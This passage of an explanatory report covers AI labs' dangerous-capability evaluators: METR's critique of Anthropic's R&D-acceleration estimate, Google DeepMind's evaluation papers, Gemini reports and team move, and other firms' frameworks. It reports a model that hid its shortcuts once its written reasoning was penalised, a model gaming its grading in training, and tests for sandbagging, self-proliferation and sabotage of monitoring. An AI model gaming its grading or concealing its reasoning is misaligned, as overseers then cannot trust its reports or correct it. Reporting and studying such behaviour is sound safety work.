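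The Mythos discoveries can be useful to Anthropic and still be true. The makers of the affected software can check whether a flaw exists, so the discoveries are much harder to exaggerate than a forecast. Five months later OpenAI, a competitor, reported similar abilities in Astra. Glasswing also kept Anthropic's strongest model away from most paying customers.

The harder problem is that a team reporting to the head of policy may choose to study and announce the dangers that best support the company's case in Washington, even if every individual result is accurate. Clark told Goldman that some of the team's hacking tests had never been published, which guards against inflated scores because models could not have learned the answers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests measure the right things.

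### Grading its own models

METR's criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggested that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This is evidence against the claim that Anthropic always exaggerates danger for effect.

Anthropic wrote in the report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code added to its main software. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reported the company's view that AI had significantly sped up its research, though it had not yet doubled the speed. The policy's threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress.

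METR could compare the public report with a private version, and Brinsa describes how they differed. Anthropic publicly put the gain at "not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

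The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. Anthropic's public wording matched its best guess but left out the uncertainty, which mattered more than the guess when the estimate was so close to a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

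METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis, based on a score that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in their own work at about 12 times. The estimate depends heavily on what is measured, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still have to wait for computing power or produce nothing useful.

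So outside grading did not remove the uncertainty, and it depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff, but it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

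There are reasons to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing from it.

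Anthropic deserves some credit for making the criticism possible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz had praised the August document for revealing much that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He also welcomed METR's investigation, but wanted fewer redactions and thought Congress should see the full evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy and the findings together and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

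Within a week of METR's reports, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Because it based the announcement on future models, it accepted the practical consequence without conceding that its August assessment had been wrong.

It is harder to say who was responsible for that assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report, named its four authors and two internal reviewers. McCandlish, rather than Graham, replied publicly in the dispute over the August report. He wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

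## Capability evaluators at Google DeepMind and other companies

Google DeepMind appears never to have named a single head of dangerous-capability evaluation. Research, responsibility and security staff share the work. Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe signed the announcement of the first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Dragan, King and Four Flynn, who ran security, signed the announcement of the third edition in September 2025.

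In late 2026, King and Dragan have the best claims to the role. King leads the AI Responsibility team, whose roughly 90 members assess whether Google's models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Dragan took charge of AI safety and alignment in early 2024. That August, she, Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar wrote in the post *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that her organisation included the Frontier Safety team, which builds and runs dangerous-capability evaluations.

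| Person | Part in the work | Years on record |
|---|---|---|
| Helen King | Leads AI Responsibility; co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council in 2025 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Anca Dragan | Leads AI safety and alignment | 2024 to 2026 |
| Rohin Shah | Leads research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including Frontier Safety in 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind; led the AGI Safety Council | 2024 to 2025 |
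| Four Flynn | Head of security; co-signed the 2025 framework announcement | 2025 |
| Allan Dafoe | Co-wrote both of the main evaluation papers and the first framework announcement | 2023 to 2024 |
| Mary Phuong | Led the 2024 evaluation paper, then moved to research on controlling AI systems | 2023 onwards |
| Toby Shevlane | Led the 2023 evaluation paper, then left the company | 2023 to 2024 |

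In 2025 King led people who assessed models and co-chaired one of the councils that could approve a release, so assessment and approval were less separate than they are on paper at OpenAI.

### The argument for testing, and the first tests

Shevlane was the lead author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which set out why developers must look for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind presented it as joint work with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, four universities and several research centres. Jack Clark, Graham's boss at Anthropic, was a co-author.

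The paper argues that developers have little control over what a model learns, so a company that sets out to build a general assistant may end up with one that can also break into computers or manipulate people. The company therefore has to test what the model can do and, separately, whether it is inclined to do harm. The paper lists nine abilities a model should be tested for, including deceiving people, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and spreading copies of itself. The results should inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether to release the model, what to tell outsiders and how closely to guard the model's files.

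The paper also proposes that when nobody knows how a model will behave, developers should treat it as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued harmful aims itself. The rule makes sense because it is easier to show that a model can do something than to prove that it never will. But it means that a well-behaved model with dangerous abilities, such as Astra, faces many of the same restrictions as a badly behaved one. The paper acknowledges that tests will miss dangers nobody has imagined and abilities that appear only when users connect a model to new tools, and that companies may trust a good result too much.

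Phuong led the follow-up, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), with Shevlane, Shah, Dragan and Dafoe among her co-authors. It tried out a set of tests on Gemini 1.0, Google's best model family at the time, in four areas:

- For persuasion and deception, paid volunteers talked to a model that was trying, for example, to get them to click a suspicious link or run unfamiliar code.
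- The cybersecurity tests included hacking puzzles in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text.
- In the self-proliferation tests, the model had to carry out steps towards surviving independently, such as obtaining money or setting up an AI system on a new server.
- The self-reasoning tests examined whether a model could work out facts about its own situation and change its own settings when that helped with a task.

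The researchers divided the long tasks into milestones, because recording only that a model failed would have shown little about how close it came to succeeding. They also had an expert choose the best of several actions the model proposed at each step, which showed how much help it needed to complete the tasks.

Google DeepMind's evaluators found no strong dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.0, but they found rudimentary ability in every area they tested, with persuasion and deception the most advanced. Forecasters they hired typically expected models to do well on such tests before 2030. The study was useful mainly as a trial of the methods. Because Gemini 1.0 was weak, the study could not show whether the tests would distinguish a nearly dangerous model from a dangerous one.

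Four months later, in her talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) saw "initial emerging hints of AI posing severe risks". Her example was an OpenAI study in which people planning a biological attack did slightly better with a language model than without one. She described evaluation as a way for technical researchers to help policy go well.

Phuong later turned to limiting the damage a dangerous model could do. According to her profile at MATS, a research training programme, she is on the Frontier Safety Loss of Control team, where she works to ensure that models running inside the company cannot cause severe harm or commit sabotage "even if they wanted to". Shevlane left to co-found Mantic, which builds AI systems for forecasting world events. His is the clearest departure among the evaluators, and it looks more like a change of field than a protest.

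Others who stayed have described the danger in stronger terms. In May 2023 Legg signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shah was the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper from April 2025 on preventing harms "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The paper calls AGI by 2030 plausible and concentrates on two dangers: people misusing AI, and AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

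### What the Gemini reports found

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When it announced the 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it reserved them for threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields, so that its evaluators also follow capabilities below the critical levels. The framework covers misuse, AI research and models that escape human direction.

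The company has not always published its findings on time. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later the company had still not published one. Google had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Users had the model before outsiders could check the evaluators' work, though the delay doesn't suggest that the evaluators had skipped it.

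By that November, Google DeepMind had a separate report on its new model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and included an exploratory section on misalignment. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical levels, though its hacking results triggered an early warning.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is much broader. The evaluators compared Argon with the critical levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and with the new tracked levels for weapons and loss of control. In the weapons tests, they also considered whether the model could tell it was being evaluated and whether it was doing badly on purpose. Manipulation takes up about twice as many pages as hacking, although OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework the year before.

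The report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Anthropic's announcement a month later that it had met its own threshold is compatible with this, since it concerned a different laboratory. But Google's finding is harder for an outsider to assess than Anthropic's. METR had spent weeks with Anthropic's internal data, while Google's report has sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation but not for AI research.

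In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a company post that accompanied the report, Dragan and Popa (2026) gave a warning about models' written reasoning, one of the evaluators' main sources of evidence. They described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

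Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google soon released a successor, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

### Google moves its risk assessors

The evaluators' place in the company changed shortly before Argon's release. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes at Google DeepMind on 5 August. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads its AI work from California, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and former chief executive, has become a strategic chairman. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) described a company under pressure to deliver quickly after delays and the loss of talented staff.

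Later that month, news broke that King's team would move from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, by early September. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that credits the American outlet Quartz, reported that several team members feared losing their independence and access to the developers. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) added a concern that the team would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, reported similar fears.

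King replied that the team's work would not change, that the team would keep its headcount and its access to Google DeepMind and computing power, and that publishing research externally would remain important. Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products.

Google was moving some of its evaluators further from the people who build its models, just after OpenAI had moved its own closer. King's staff now work in a division whose job includes persuading governments to trust Google, which is similar to the conflict of interest that critics see at Anthropic. King's reported assurances cover access and resources, but not whether her team could delay a release over the objections of Global Affairs or Google DeepMind.

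Cybersecurity has a separate leadership post, which Google advertised in California in May 2026 at $262,000 to $365,000 a year plus equity (*AI Cybersecurity Team Lead, DeepMind*, 2026). The lead would run a "cyberattack safety team" that prevents misuse of Google's models and improves Gemini's ability to defend computer systems. The listed duties, such as overseeing misuse filters and defences in production, have more to do with safeguards than with measuring what a model can do, so the post is much narrower than OpenAI's Head of Preparedness.

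### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, names no head of capability assessment. Researchers inside and outside the company provide evidence on cyber, chemical and biological threats, and unnamed "senior-level decision-makers" review it. The framework requires Meta to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made freely available.

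The best-known safety figure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is Dan Hendrycks, who has been an outside adviser since the company's launch in July 2023. He directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement that Legg signed. xAI has not presented him as the person who runs its capability tests. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its *Grok 4 model card* (2025) about six weeks later, after researchers at rival companies had criticised the lack of safety documentation. According to the card, the model beat human experts on some biology tests but remained below a human professional at hacking. xAI added safeguards to make it refuse requests that could lead to serious injury or threaten national security.

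Microsoft divides the role. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, publicly represents its policies, while Ram Shankar Siva Kumar has led its AI red team, which looks for many kinds of failure besides catastrophic ones. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Siva Kumar and his colleagues concluded that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) leaves decisions on the most dangerous models to executive officers or people they choose.

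Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) lists job titles rather than names. If a model crosses a threshold, the evaluators must report it to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's AGI division when the framework came out, left at the end of 2025, and Peter DeSantis took over that work. In July 2025 Amazon published its first full assessment under the framework. The company used benchmarks, expert red teams and uplift trials to test whether its Nova Premier model could help with weapons, hacking or AI research, and judged the model safe to release.
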